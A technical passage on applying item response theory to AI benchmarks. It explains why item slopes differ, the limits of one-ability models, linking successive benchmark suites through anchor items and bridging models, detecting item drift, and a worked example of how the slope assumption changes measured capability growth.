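A plot of slope against difficulty can show a false link between the two. In the two-parameter model, an item's logit at ability 0 is −ab, where a is the slope and b is the difficulty. If that logit is −2, the difficulty is 2 when the slope is 1 and 4 when the slope is 0.5. An error that makes a hard item look too shallow therefore also makes it look too hard. Also plotting the slope against the item's logit at a fixed, typical ability helps to reveal this problem.

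### Why slopes differ between items

#### A spread of difficulties flattens a benchmark's curve

A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallower curve, as noted earlier. To see how much shallower, suppose every question has a slope of 1 and the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean b and standard deviation s. The logistic curve σ(x) is close to the cumulative normal curve Φ(x/1.7). Averaging a cumulative normal curve over normally distributed difficulties gives another one with a larger variance:

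expected score ≈ Φ((θ − b) / √(1.7² + s²)) ≈ σ((θ − b) / √(1 + s²/2.89))

The benchmark's slope is therefore about 1/√(1 + s²/2.89), since 1.7² = 2.89. This gives 0.86 when s = 1 and 0.49 when s = 3, both within 10% of the exact slope at the middle of the curve.

Two benchmarks made of equally discriminating questions can thus differ in slope by a factor of 1.75. More discriminating questions only partly make up for a wide spread of difficulty. Even if every question perfectly separated systems above a certain ability from those below it, a benchmark with s = 3 would have a slope of only 0.57. An analyst who has only average scores cannot tell whether a benchmark's slope is shallow because its questions discriminate poorly or because their difficulty varies widely. A one-parameter model of whole benchmarks in effect assumes that they all have a similar spread of difficulty.

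#### Tasks with many steps have no constant slope

Now suppose a task has n independent, equally hard steps and fails if any one of them fails. Each step succeeds with probability p = σ(θ − b), so the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. Its logit is

n ln p − ln(1 − pⁿ)

As ability rises, p grows at the rate p(1 − p). Differentiating the logit gives its slope:

n(1 − p) / (1 − pⁿ)

| Steps | Slope at 10% success | Slope at 50% success | Slope at 90% success |
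|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.29 | 1.34 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.38 | 1.05 |

The curve for a ten-step task is more than twice as steep where systems succeed 10% of the time as where they succeed 90% of the time. Because of this asymmetry, the single slope that a two-parameter model estimates depends on which systems took the test. If researchers refit the model as systems improve, the task will seem to become less discriminating even though the task itself has not changed.

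Real tasks may not meet these assumptions, for example when an agent notices and corrects a mistake. If a system has ten independent attempts and needs only one success, the pattern reverses, and the slope rises from 1.05 at 10% success to 2.29 at 90%.

*Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* describes a psychometric model for such curves, the logistic positive exponent model. It raises the two-parameter probability to a power that reflects the number of steps. A power of 1 gives the ordinary two-parameter model.

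*Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items* (Bolt, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 648 people taking an information technology exam. A computer showed the answer options one at a time, and a candidate had to judge each one correctly. The position of the last correct option was random, so the same question required more judgements from some candidates than from others. More judgements made the same question harder and more discriminating. For questions with one correct option, the success rate fell from 64% with one judgement to 31% with four, while the correlation between success on the question and the total score rose from 0.22 to 0.40.

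The exponent model also fitted better than a two-parameter model with a separate difficulty and slope for every number of judgements, and it spread the most able candidates further apart. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the number of steps was random, but it comes from people rather than AI systems. If long AI tasks behave the same way, the assumed curve will affect the estimated distances between the strongest systems.

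#### Guessing, wrong answer keys and saturation

Guessing flattens the curve for weak systems. Suppose a system knows the answer to a four-option question with probability k and otherwise guesses. Its success rate is P = 0.25 + 0.75k, and the slope of the logit of P is k/P times the slope of the logit of k. The slope is therefore 31% of the original at k = 10% and 97% at k = 90%.

Paquin and Jain measured how fast each system's accuracy fell as science and mathematics questions demanded more reasoning. Accuracy fell faster for more able systems, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the slope of accuracy. This correlation can be misleading, because simulated answers with a 25% guessing floor and no such difference between systems gave a correlation of −0.90. When Paquin and Jain added the floor to their model, only a small effect remained.

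Wrong answer keys flatten the curve for strong systems. A re-check of 5,984 MMLU questions found errors in 374 (6.25%), and these had a much higher average difficulty than the rest (1.86 against −0.10). If systems never score on these questions, the highest possible score is 93.75%. For a system that would get 90% of sound questions right, the benchmark's curve is then only 64% as steep as an error-free curve at the same score.

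Saturation is a different problem, because it removes the evidence about the slope. If all but two systems pass an item, its estimated slope depends almost entirely on where those two rank in ability. Regularisation keeps the estimate within bounds, but it then comes mostly from the analyst's prior.

### What separate slopes cannot repair

#### Several abilities

When slopes are positive, the two-parameter model assumes that a more able system has a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this holds, using 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In one task, which asks whether a person is telling the truth, BgGPT correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No".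 Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. No set of positive slopes can reproduce this, because the more able system should do at least as well on both groups of questions.

The study's most striking comparison does not by itself refute the idea that the questions measure a single ability. A version of Phi-3-mini and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 had totals only 14 correct answers apart, but exactly one of them was right on 2,158 questions (37%). Two systems that each had an independent 56% chance of answering each question correctly would disagree more often, on about 49% of the questions.

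Luo and colleagues' stronger evidence is that adding a map to their model improves its predictions. The map gives systems and questions positions, and the model lowers the chance of success as the distance between them grows. In a sample of 100 systems, adding the map reduced the average prediction error (log loss) on hidden responses from 0.3538 to 0.3320. The comparison model already gave each system a separate effect for every combination of task and correct answer.

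They also adjusted the scores to remove each system's estimated tendency to do well on questions with particular answers. After this adjustment, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. The adjusted ranking may not be better, because in a separate test of 17 systems, a similar adjustment reduced agreement with a ranking based on the full text of the answers from 0.98 to 0.88.

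A single ability leaves out more on some sets of benchmarks than on others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities across its eight benchmarks and three factors explained 77%. Systems that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Adding a second ability to the model improved the log-likelihood of held-out systems' responses by about 0.022 per response.

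On MMLU, the gain was far smaller. Paquin and Jain found that separating ability in science and mathematics from ability in the other subjects improved the prediction of hidden responses by only about 0.0003 per response. They estimated a correlation of 0.965 between the two abilities. Most systems had nearly the same standing on both, but systems tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, were notably stronger in science and mathematics. If such systems become more common over time, the distinction could affect a trend even though it hardly matters for the average system.

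*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. It found a strong general ability and abilities specific to each benchmark, and concluded that assuming a single ability was untenable. In every structure it tested, some pairs of items remained related after accounting for ability. An item response model treats such pairs as independent evidence, so it overstates how precisely it measures a system.

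#### Items that behave differently for different groups

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if systems of equal ability from two groups have different chances of success on it. Giving each item its own slope does not solve DIF, because each item still has only one curve for all groups.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested for DIF between English and other languages. It aligned the scales using the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty rankings, then checked whether the remaining items had become easier or harder. Of these tested items, 48.3% had shifted significantly on MGSM, which contains school maths problems, and 31.8% had on MMLU. The average shift across all tested items was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. Aligning the scales had already removed each language's overall difficulty, so these shifts are specific to particular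 items. The systems all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may cope better with translation.

DIF also occurs between model families. Paquin and Jain sorted systems into ten ability bands and compared each family's odds of success with those of Llama systems in the same band. They flagged DIF in 30.2% of MMLU questions for Yi, 42.9% for Mixtral and 44.9% for Solar. If the dominant family changes over time, the measured trend could therefore change partly because of which questions the test contains.

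Some apparent DIF may come from fitting the wrong curve. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) warns that fitting a symmetrical curve to asymmetrical data can distort the ability scale or the item parameters and look like a difference between groups. This is likely with long tasks, so it is worth checking the shape of the curve before attributing the DIF to the item.

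#### Near-copies counted as independent systems

Public leaderboards contain many fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of the same systems. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 entries contained only 869 distinct systems and 50 combinations of base family and size. Hardy and colleagues point out that treating such entries as independent overstates precision and skews the results towards the largest families.

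Duplicate systems also undermine the likelihood-ratio test. If a benchmark's 817 items truly have equal slopes, the test statistic should average about 816. Listing every system twice would double the statistic to about 1,632 without adding any information, and the test would reject equal slopes with p below 10⁻⁵⁰.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the test statistics were 2.6 to 5.7 times the value expected under equal slopes. Near-copies among the roughly 170 systems could explain the lowest statistic if those systems carried only as much information as 65 independent ones, and the highest if they carried only as much as 30. Alibaba alone supplied 36 of the 192 systems, so the lower results are less secure than their p-values suggest, though the highest are hard to explain by near-copies.

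Near-copies can distort the other checks too. If one version of a system is in the fitting data and another is in the held-out data, the slopes will seem to predict new systems when they are predicting another version of a system already in the fitting data. Analysts should therefore keep each family of systems together when they split the data.

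## Linking successive benchmark suites with anchor items

Because benchmarks saturate, a capability scale that covers several years has to use successive test suites. If an analyst fits one item response model to the scores from an old suite and another to the scores from a new one, each fit has its own arbitrary zero and, in the two-parameter model, its own arbitrary unit. An ability of 1.5 in one fit may therefore differ from an ability of 1.5 in the other. *Linking* puts the results on one scale. Any error in the link causes an error in the trend at the point where the suites change.

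### Anchor items, bridging models and reference benchmarks

The word "anchor" has three meanings in this field. An *anchor item* is a question or benchmark that belongs to both suites. If the item has not changed, any difference between its estimated difficulties in the two fits comes from the scales, so the analyst can use that difference to calculate the link. A *bridging model* is an AI system that took both suites, and its two ability estimates provide a link. A *reference benchmark*, such as WinoGrande in the earlier version of the ECI, only sets the zero and unit of a scale, so changing it changes the numbers without adding a link. If two suites share no items and no systems, the relation between their scales remains unknown even if each has its own reference benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1.

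The ECI treats whole benchmarks as items, so a benchmark that stays in use for years works as an anchor item, and every system with scores on both older and newer benchmarks is a bridging model. Some of these links are much weaker than others. GPT-4, for example, scored close to the maximum on GSM8K and close to zero on OTIS Mock AIME, so its scores are little help in estimating how much harder OTIS Mock AIME is. Links are also weak when few systems have scores on both sets of benchmarks, as with Anthropic's internal and public benchmarks.

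In human testing, a simple way to link two versions of an exam is to use people who took both. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* did this by estimating each person's ability separately on each version, then finding the straight-line conversion that gave the two sets of abilities the same mean and standard deviation. It flagged people whose two results disagreed strongly and reported the link with and without them.

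AI systems are better suited than people to linking tests through shared test-takers, since they do not tire and can answer thousands of questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) had every system answer every question, so it could divide a large benchmark into parts, fit each part separately and link them using the whole set of systems. Linking successive suites this way is harder because companies withdraw old systems, and those that remain may score close to zero on a new suite.

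Noise in the ability estimates can also distort the unit. Suppose the bridging models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 on both scales, but the new suite adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The new suite's estimates then have a standard deviation of 1.12, and rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1 makes all later growth look 11% slower than it was.

### A shift in one model, a shift and a unit in the other

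If the item response model holds in both suites, a straight line converts one scale into the other:

θ_old = A·θ_new + B

The item parameters convert in the same way, with b_old = A·b_new + B and a_old = a_new / A. A converts the unit and B shifts the scale. The conversion leaves every predicted score unchanged.

In the one-parameter model the unit is the logit in both fits, so A is 1 and only B needs estimating. The simplest estimate is the mean of the anchors' old difficulties minus the mean of their new ones. Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021), in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, also tried giving more weight to anchors with more precisely estimated difficulties, but this made a negligible difference in their simulations.

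The two-parameter model needs both numbers. *Mean–sigma* linking takes them from the anchors' difficulties:

A = SD(old difficulties) / SD(new difficulties)

B = mean(old difficulties) − A × mean(new difficulties)

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the old fit and −0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 in the new one. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so A = 2. The means are 0 and −0.4, so B = 0 − 2 × (−0.4) = 0.8, and the link is θ_old = 2θ_new + 0.8. If each fit sets its systems' average ability to 0 and their standard deviation to 1, the new systems' average ability is 0.8 units higher than the old systems' on the old scale, and their abilities are twice as spread out.

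Now suppose the third anchor's answers leak into the training data of the new systems, and its difficulty in the new fit falls by 0.5, from 0.1 to −0.4. The standard deviation of the anchors' new difficulties is then 0.289, so A rises to 3.46 and B to 1.96. A system with an ability of 1 in the new fit moves from 2.8 to 5.43 on the old scale. Growth of one new unit a year now converts to 3.46 old units instead of 2, so a single leaked item makes growth look 73% faster.

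In a one-parameter link, if the difficulty of one of three anchors falls by 0.5, the average changes by 0.17 and every new system moves up by that amount. This adds a small step to the trend where the suites change but leaves the gaps between new systems the same. A wrong multiplier would instead change the growth rate for as long as the new suite is in use. The one-parameter link avoids this error by assuming that the unit is the same in both suites. If the items' slopes are unequal, that assumption can be wrong, and the anchors will not correct it.

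The example exaggerates the danger because it has only three anchors. If 21 anchors were evenly spread over the same range and the hardest one leaked, the multiplier would rise from 2 to 2.15, an error of about 8%. The direction of the error also depends on which anchor leaks. In the three-anchor example, the same leak in the easiest anchor would have lowered the multiplier to 1.31.

### Matching curves instead of difficulties

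Mean–sigma linking gives full weight to an error in an anchor's difficulty, even when the error hardly affects any predicted score. For example, a system of ability 0 has a success rate of 0.2% on an item with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 6, and 0.03% on an item with the same slope and a difficulty of 8. The two items would be indistinguishable on most tests, but the two-unit difference may greatly change the standard deviation of the anchor difficulties.

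*Mean–mean* linking in the two-parameter model takes the multiplier from the slopes instead, as the anchors' average slope in the new fit divided by their average slope in the old one. *Characteristic-curve* methods use the slopes and difficulties together. A computer tries different values of A and B and, for each pair, redraws the new curves on the old scale. It keeps the pair that brings the new curves closest to the old ones. The Haebara method compares the anchors one by one and minimises

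∫ Σ (P_old − P_new)² w(θ) dθ

where P_old and P_new are an anchor's two curves on the old scale, Σ adds over the anchors, and w(θ) gives more weight to abilities that matter more. The Stocking–Lord method adds up the differences before squaring them:

∫ [Σ (P_old − P_new)]² w(θ) dθ

It therefore matches the expected total score on all the anchors, so an anchor that has become easier can offset one that has become harder.

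The choice of method matters in the three-anchor example. Here, the anchors have a slope of 1 in the old fit and 2 in the new one, the leak changes the difficulty but not the slope, and abilities are weighted by a standard normal distribution on the old scale.

| Linking method | Multiplier without leak | Multiplier with leak | Shift with leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean–mean | 2 | 2 | 1.13 |
| Haebara | 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
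| Mean–sigma | 2 | 3.46 | 1.96 |

Mean–mean linking does best here only because the slope stayed the same. A real leak would probably change the slope, because systems exposed to the answers succeed regardless of their ability.

*Separate Versus Concurrent Estimation of IRT Item Parameters* (Hanson and Beguin, 1999) compared these methods on simulated 60-item mathematics tests with 1,000 or 3,000 test takers per form. The Haebara and Stocking–Lord methods had substantially smaller errors than mean–mean and mean–sigma, mainly because their results varied less from sample to sample. Errors were larger for every method when the second group was one standard deviation more able than the first, and successive generations of AI systems can differ by more than that.

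Samples in AI evaluation are usually smaller too. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) simulated chains of three linked tests with groups of 25, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. It ran each of 400 combinations of conditions 1,000 times and compared the estimated abilities with the true ones.

| Linking method | Correlation with true ability | Typical error in ability |
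|---|---|---|
| Mean–sigma | 0.81 | 23.06 |
| Mean–mean | 0.80 | 7.06 |
| Stocking–Lord | 0.87 | 3.09 |
| Haebara | 0.88 | 1.20 |

The error column gives the root mean square error, and the true abilities had a standard deviation of about 1. Most of the error comes from the small groups. Averaged over linking methods, it was 40.19 with 25 test takers and 0.56 with 500. Weber and colleagues describe the effect of the linking method as relatively small, which is a fair reading of the correlations and suits their interest in selecting students by rank. For estimating a growth rate, the errors matter more than the correlations, and the errors for mean–sigma and Haebara differ nearly twentyfold.

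### Fitting all the data together

An analyst can avoid a separate linking step by fitting both suites at once, giving each anchor a single difficulty and slope. *IRT Equating using mirt*, a tutorial on a standard program, explains that the fit treats questions a test taker never saw as missing data. The ECI uses this approach, fitting the scores of all its systems on all its benchmarks together.

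The joint method requires software that allows the groups to differ in ability, and all the original data. It uses the data efficiently because it estimates the anchor items from both groups' responses. Hanson and Beguin found that it usually had smaller errors than separate fits, but not with every program. They simulated data from the model they fitted, so they did not test how joint fits perform when the model is wrong.

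Joint fits can also fail to converge. Fischer and colleagues simulated four waves of tests with 25 questions each, linked by three to nine anchors. Only 813 of their 1,600 joint fits converged, while all the separate fits did.

Joint fitting has two further drawbacks for measuring trends. Old systems are re-estimated with each new batch of data, so the measured growth between two of them can change even if neither is retested. A joint fit also gives each anchor only one set of parameters, which hides any change in the anchor over time. Hanson reports several cases in which comparing two separate sets of estimates exposed serious problems that a single set would have hidden. Hanson and Beguin recommend running separate fits as a check, even when the published results come from a joint fit, and trying several linking methods to see whether they disagree. In the three-anchor example, getting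 multipliers of 2, 2.3 and 3.46 from the same data would be a warning of such problems.

### Holding old item parameters fixed

*Fixed-parameter calibration* keeps the anchors' difficulties and slopes at their old values while the analyst estimates the new items. This puts new results on the old scale and leaves earlier abilities as published. The drawback is that a leaked anchor also keeps its old difficulty. Easier items and more able systems both produce more correct answers, so with the anchor's difficulty fixed, the extra correct answers raise the ability estimates. The new items that these systems fail then appear harder than they are.

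In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) apply this method to language models. They first fit a two-parameter model to one dataset, group its questions by their item parameters, and keep the most representative question of each group as an anchor. For each new dataset, they estimate the item parameters while holding the parameters of all existing anchors fixed, then choose new anchors in the same way. A new system answers only the anchors, and the item response model predicts its accuracy on the full datasets. This model represents a system's ability with several numbers rather than one.

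The method was tested on 395 systems with results on six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and on 428 systems with results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. In both tests, the datasets were added one at a time in random order. With 100 anchors per dataset, predictions were within two to three percentage points of the true accuracy on average, and the error stayed stable as datasets were added. The method did about as well as refitting everything jointly, which takes more work with each added dataset.

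Anchors had a modest advantage over a random sample of questions. On the leaderboard datasets, the rank correlation with the full results was 0.88 with 25 anchors per dataset, against 0.82 for random questions, and 0.94 against 0.91 with 100. On MMLU, random questions did as well as the model with 25 or more per subject. Both reached 0.98 with 100 per subject, but some MMLU subjects, such as abstract algebra, have only 100 questions.

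Adding a dataset also requires enough systems that have answered both the new questions and the old anchors. On the leaderboard datasets, the errors were unstable with 25 such systems and became reliable at about 100, while 25 were enough on MMLU.

These results support using fixed anchors to predict scores and rankings with little computation, but they are weaker evidence about trends. Because datasets were added in random order rather than as systems improved, the experiment could not reproduce the usual problem of old anchors being too easy for new systems. It also did not test the effect of anchors leaking between steps. Habba and colleagues measured success by accuracy and rank, which can both look good while the unit of the ability scale slowly changes.

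### How many anchors, and which ones

A common rule in educational testing is that anchors should make up about a fifth of a test. Weber and colleagues cite an older study in which 10 to 30 anchors worked well alongside 45 other questions, but five did not. In their own simulations, the typical error in ability fell from 24.98 when anchors were 5% of the test to 2.46 when they were 20%, with no further gain at 25%. The 5% condition included 20-question tests with a single anchor, and no method can reliably estimate a unit from one anchor. Longer tests and larger groups partly made up for a smaller share of anchors.

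The one-parameter model needs fewer anchor items because it estimates only a shift. When the slopes were equal, Fischer and colleagues recovered average growth about as well with three anchors as with nine. When the slopes varied moderately, with a standard deviation of 0.14, the estimates were less accurate, and they advise an anchor share above 20%. The fitted slopes of AI benchmarks vary far more than this.

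When an AI suite consists of whole benchmarks, a fifth of the items may be only one or two anchors. A suite of ten benchmarks that keeps two from the previous year meets the one-fifth rule, but any two points lie on a straight line, so a mean–sigma link would fit both anchors perfectly even if one had leaked. Question-level results make it much easier to have enough anchors.

The difficulty of anchor items matters as well as their number. An item is most informative when its success rate is near 50%, but an anchor has to measure both old and new systems. Suppose the two groups differ by 4 logits. An anchor at the old systems' level has success rates of 50% for those systems and 98% for the new ones, while an anchor halfway between the groups has rates of 12% and 88%. With equal slopes and equal numbers of old and new systems, the halfway anchor estimates the shift with about a third of the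 sampling variance, because a 98% success rate gives so little information about the new systems.

A two-parameter link also needs anchors at different difficulties, since their spread helps fix the unit. The evidence does not favour one distribution of difficulty. Born, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration*, compared anchors that followed a bell curve, were spread evenly, or were all very easy or very hard, and found no substantial difference in the precision of the item estimates. But anchors that cover only part of the range can leave the strongest systems unmeasured. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* notes that its fixed anchor set locates a system poorly if it falls outside the range of the systems used for calibration. To address this, it generates new items near that system's limit and adds them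 to the scale.

Weber and colleagues found that more discriminating anchors, those with steeper slopes, improved the estimates of ability. But when Habba and colleagues replaced their representative anchors with the questions that had the highest slopes, prediction errors rose substantially because those questions came from a narrow part of the item range. It is safer to divide the items into bands of difficulty than to choose by slope alone. Within each band, the anchors should be items whose slopes were high in both halves of a split sample, since the steepest estimates are often partly due to chance.

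Anchors also need correct answer keys. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of GSM8K's questions have faults, including an answer key that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Removing the faulty questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second among 11 systems. An analyst who corrects an anchor's key also needs to rescore the old systems' answers, because an item scored with a different key in each suite is effectively two different items.

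### Detecting item drift

*Item drift* is a change in an item's difficulty or discrimination over time. Causes include leaked answers and changes in what developers train their systems to do. Analysts usually check for drift by fitting the suites separately, linking them, and looking for anchors that lie far from their expected position. A drifted anchor also distorts the link, so they remove the worst cases, link the suites again and repeat the check.

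Born and colleagues remove anchors with a statistically significant change until no such anchors are left or fewer than two anchors remain. If fewer than two remain, the old scale is lost and they start a new one. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, use a simpler rule for the Duolingo English Test. They make a provisional mean–sigma link, drop the 10% of anchors that fit it worst, and repeat this up to five times. The final link uses a robust form of the Haebara method, in which a large discrepancy counts roughly in proportion to its size instead of its square, so a few bad anchors have less influence.

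This approach requires the anchor set as a whole to stay the same, though individual anchors may change. Jewsbury and colleagues linked four quarterly fits, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test takers, and compared the result with one fit to all the data. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.998, and the logarithms of the slopes at 0.991. They also repeated the link for 200 sets of plausible parameter values to carry the uncertainty in A and B into the final estimates. An analyst with a Bayesian fit of AI benchmarks could do the same, so that the margins of error around a trend include the uncertainty from linking.

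AI evaluations have far fewer test takers, so a drift check can detect only large changes in an item's difficulty. With n systems that each have about a 50% chance on an item with a slope of 1, the standard error of its difficulty is at best 2/√n, or 0.5 for 16 systems. To detect a fall of 0.5 between two fits at two standard errors, an analyst would need about 128 systems in each fit.

With too few anchors, the analyst may also be unable to tell which one changed. In the three-anchor example, the new difficulties after the leak are −0.9, −0.4 and −0.4. They fit equally well whether the third anchor became easier and A is 2, or the second became harder by 0.25 and A is 4. The anchors' slopes may help the analyst decide, as may knowing which questions appeared online.

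A leak that affects all anchors equally is the hardest to find. If all three difficulties in the example fell by 0.5, they would still lie on a perfect line with a multiplier of 2, but the shift would rise from 0.8 to 1.8. Every new system's estimated ability would then rise by one unit on the old scale. Comparing the anchors with one another could not reveal this, but bridging models can, provided that their developers finished training them before the answers leaked, because their two ability estimates do not depend on how later systems handle the anchors. If the link through items and the link through systems clearly disagree, there is reason to suspect the anchors. Another safeguard is to keep some anchors private from the start and check whether they give the same link as the public ones.

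### Re-running old systems and replacing anchors

A bridging model works only if it is the same test taker on both suites. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook points out that on tests of AI agents, the test taker is a combination of a language model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. An old model that took the old suite with a basic scaffold and the new suite with a better one will seem to have improved. The link will then make the new suite look easier than it is and understate the ability of systems that took only that suite.

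Even small differences in set-up can matter. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that changing only the date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions a language model receives before a user's question, affected evaluation results. The ECI takes each system's highest score across settings, so a bridging model's scores on two benchmarks may come from different settings. Analysts should therefore re-run the old systems on both suites with the same prompts, tools, limits and number of attempts as the new ones. If an old system is no longer available, its published scores can stay in the data, but analysts should check whether the link changes without them.

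Once nearly all systems pass an anchor item, it provides little information about either the shift or the unit. A leaked item is worse because it biases the link. The analyst should stop using either kind of item as an anchor from the date the problem began, but can keep the earlier results, which still help to measure the older systems. The replacement has to enter the suite before the old anchor leaves, so that at least one group of systems takes both.

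Repeated replacement turns the link into a chain. If A₁ and B₁ convert the third suite to the second, and A₂ and B₂ convert the second to the first, the combined link is

θ_first = A₂A₁·θ_third + A₂B₁ + B₂

Errors in the multipliers compound across links. If each of five links overstates the unit by 5%, the last suite's unit is 28% too large. If the errors are instead random and independent, the typical error is about 11%. In a one-parameter chain, errors in the shift only add, so five errors of 0.1 logits in the same direction total 0.5 logits. Analysts can limit both kinds of error by keeping some sound anchors for several generations and by testing a few old systems on the newest suite to link it directly to the first.

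## Working out how the choice changes a trend

Suppose that five AI systems come out one year apart and that during those years the testers switch from an older benchmark, A, to a harder one, B.

| Year of release | Score on A | Logit on A | Score on B | Logit on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | −1 | | |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | | |
| 2 | 73% | 1 | 12% | −2 |
| 3 | 88% | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | | | 88% | 2 |

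The scores rise every year on both benchmarks. Whether progress sped up after year 2 depends on how steep B is compared with A.

### One bridging model fits any growth rate

Suppose at first that nobody ran the year-3 system on A, so that the year-2 system is the only bridging model. Fixing A's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1 sets the zero and the unit, and the abilities in years 0, 1 and 2 are then −1, 0 and 1 under either model. The year-2 system has a logit of −2 on B, so

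a_B(1 − b_B) = −2, which gives b_B = 1 + 2/a_B

The year-3 system scores 50% on B, so its ability equals b_B. The year-4 system's ability is another 2/a_B higher. Ability therefore grows by 2/a_B per year after year 2.

The one-parameter model sets a_B to 1. The five abilities are then −1, 0, 1, 3 and 5, with yearly gains of 1, 1, 2 and 2, so the analyst reports that the rate of progress doubled. If B is really twice as steep as A, the abilities are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and growth was a steady 1 a year. If B's slope is 4, yearly growth slowed from 1 to 0.5. All three slopes fit the six scores exactly.

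Six scores are too few to test the one-parameter model or to determine the two-parameter model. The one-parameter model has five abilities and two difficulties, less one number fixed by convention, which makes six unknowns. It therefore fits the six scores perfectly whether or not it is right. The two-parameter model has seven unknowns for the same scores. Software will still return an answer, but that answer will depend on the starting values or the penalty. A single bridging model determines the shift between two scales but not the unit.

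The same gap in the data can hide a real change. If the scores on B had been 27%, 50% and 73%, equal slopes would have given steady growth of 1 a year, while a_B = 2 would have meant growth had halved. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes the general possibility that progress slows while new benchmarks separate systems over narrower and narrower ranges of ability, and that the two changes cancel out.

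### A second bridging model and its margin of error

The year-3 system's score of 88% on A lets us estimate B's slope. Between years 2 and 3, the logit rises by 1 on A and by 2 on B. The same gain in ability produced both rises, so their ratio equals the ratio of the slopes, which gives a_B = 2. With this estimate, ability grew at a constant rate.

How firm the estimate is depends on the number of questions. If a benchmark has n equally hard questions and the answers are independent, the sampling variance of a logit is 1/(n·p(1 − p)). With 100 questions per benchmark:

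- Gain on A: the variance is 0.051 at 73% and 0.095 at 88%. The sum is 0.146, so the gain is 1 ± 0.38.
- Gain on B: the variance is 0.095 at 12% and 0.040 at 50%. The sum is 0.135, so the gain is 2 ± 0.37.

The relative errors are 38% and 18%. For a ratio, they combine as √(0.38² + 0.18²), or about 42%. The slope of B is therefore about 2 ± 0.85.

Within one standard error, the slope a_B ranges from 1.15 to 2.85, so later growth, 2/a_B, ranges from 1.7 down to 0.7 a year. Within two standard errors, calculated on the logarithm of the slope, growth ranges from 0.43 to 2.3 a year, which includes both a halving and a doubling. These ranges leave out the sampling error in the year-4 score. Including it raises the relative error in the last year's growth from 42% to 48%.

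A significance test does not settle the choice. The two gains differ by 1 logit with a standard error of 0.53, so z is about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. *Common-Item (or Common Person) Equating with Different Test Discriminations* (Burga León, 2008) gives the customary Rasch advice for this situation. If the data are compatible with equal units, the analyst keeps one unit for both tests. The analyst converts one scale into the other, as with Fahrenheit and Celsius, only when the units clearly differ.

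Fitting the one-parameter model jointly to all seven scores gives abilities of about −1, 0, 0.83, 2.39 and 4.53. Average growth is 0.91 a year before year 2 and 1.85 after it, so growth still roughly doubles. The fit misses each of the four bridging scores by about 3.5 percentage points, and sampling error on such scores is 3 to 5 points. An analyst could therefore follow accepted practice, pass the fit test and report a doubling, even though the best two-parameter estimate from the same data is no change in the growth rate. However, Burga León adds that tests known to work differently, such as those from different publishers, should normally have separate units. Most pairs of AI benchmarks fit that description, which is a good reason not to make equal slopes the default here.

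More questions would make the slope estimate more precise. With 1,000 per benchmark, the slope is 2 ± 0.27, which puts later growth between about 0.9 and 1.2. A wider gap in ability between the bridging models would also help. If the testers also run the year-1 system on B, where a slope of 2 predicts a score of 1.8%, they can compare years 1 and 3. The error in the slope is then 0.54 with only 100 questions, although this estimate rests on about two correct answers. Running the year-4 system on A, where it should score about 95%, gives nearly as small an error.

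Neither remedy deals with a system that is unusually good at one benchmark. If B's true slope were 1.5 and the year-3 system had special training worth half a logit on B, its gain there would again be 2 logits, so the estimated slope would still be 2. Adding questions would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it. The analyst needs more bridging models, preferably from different developers.

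### Growth in the one-parameter model

*The Zero-Discrimination Paradox*, a short note on the Rasch model, contains the algebra behind the apparent doubling. If every item has the same slope a, then a(θ − b) = aθ − ab, so a one-parameter model fits the data just as well with abilities of aθ and difficulties of ab. A constant slope is harmless, because it only changes the unit. The trouble comes when a changes along the way:

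measured slope ratio = true slope ratio × (slope of later items / slope of earlier items)

With a mixture of items, the multiplier is an average. A small true gain d raises the expected score on an item by aP(1 − P)d, whereas the one-parameter model expects a rise of P(1 − P) for each unit of ability. Matching the total score gives, approximately,

measured gain = d × ΣaP(1 − P) / ΣP(1 − P)

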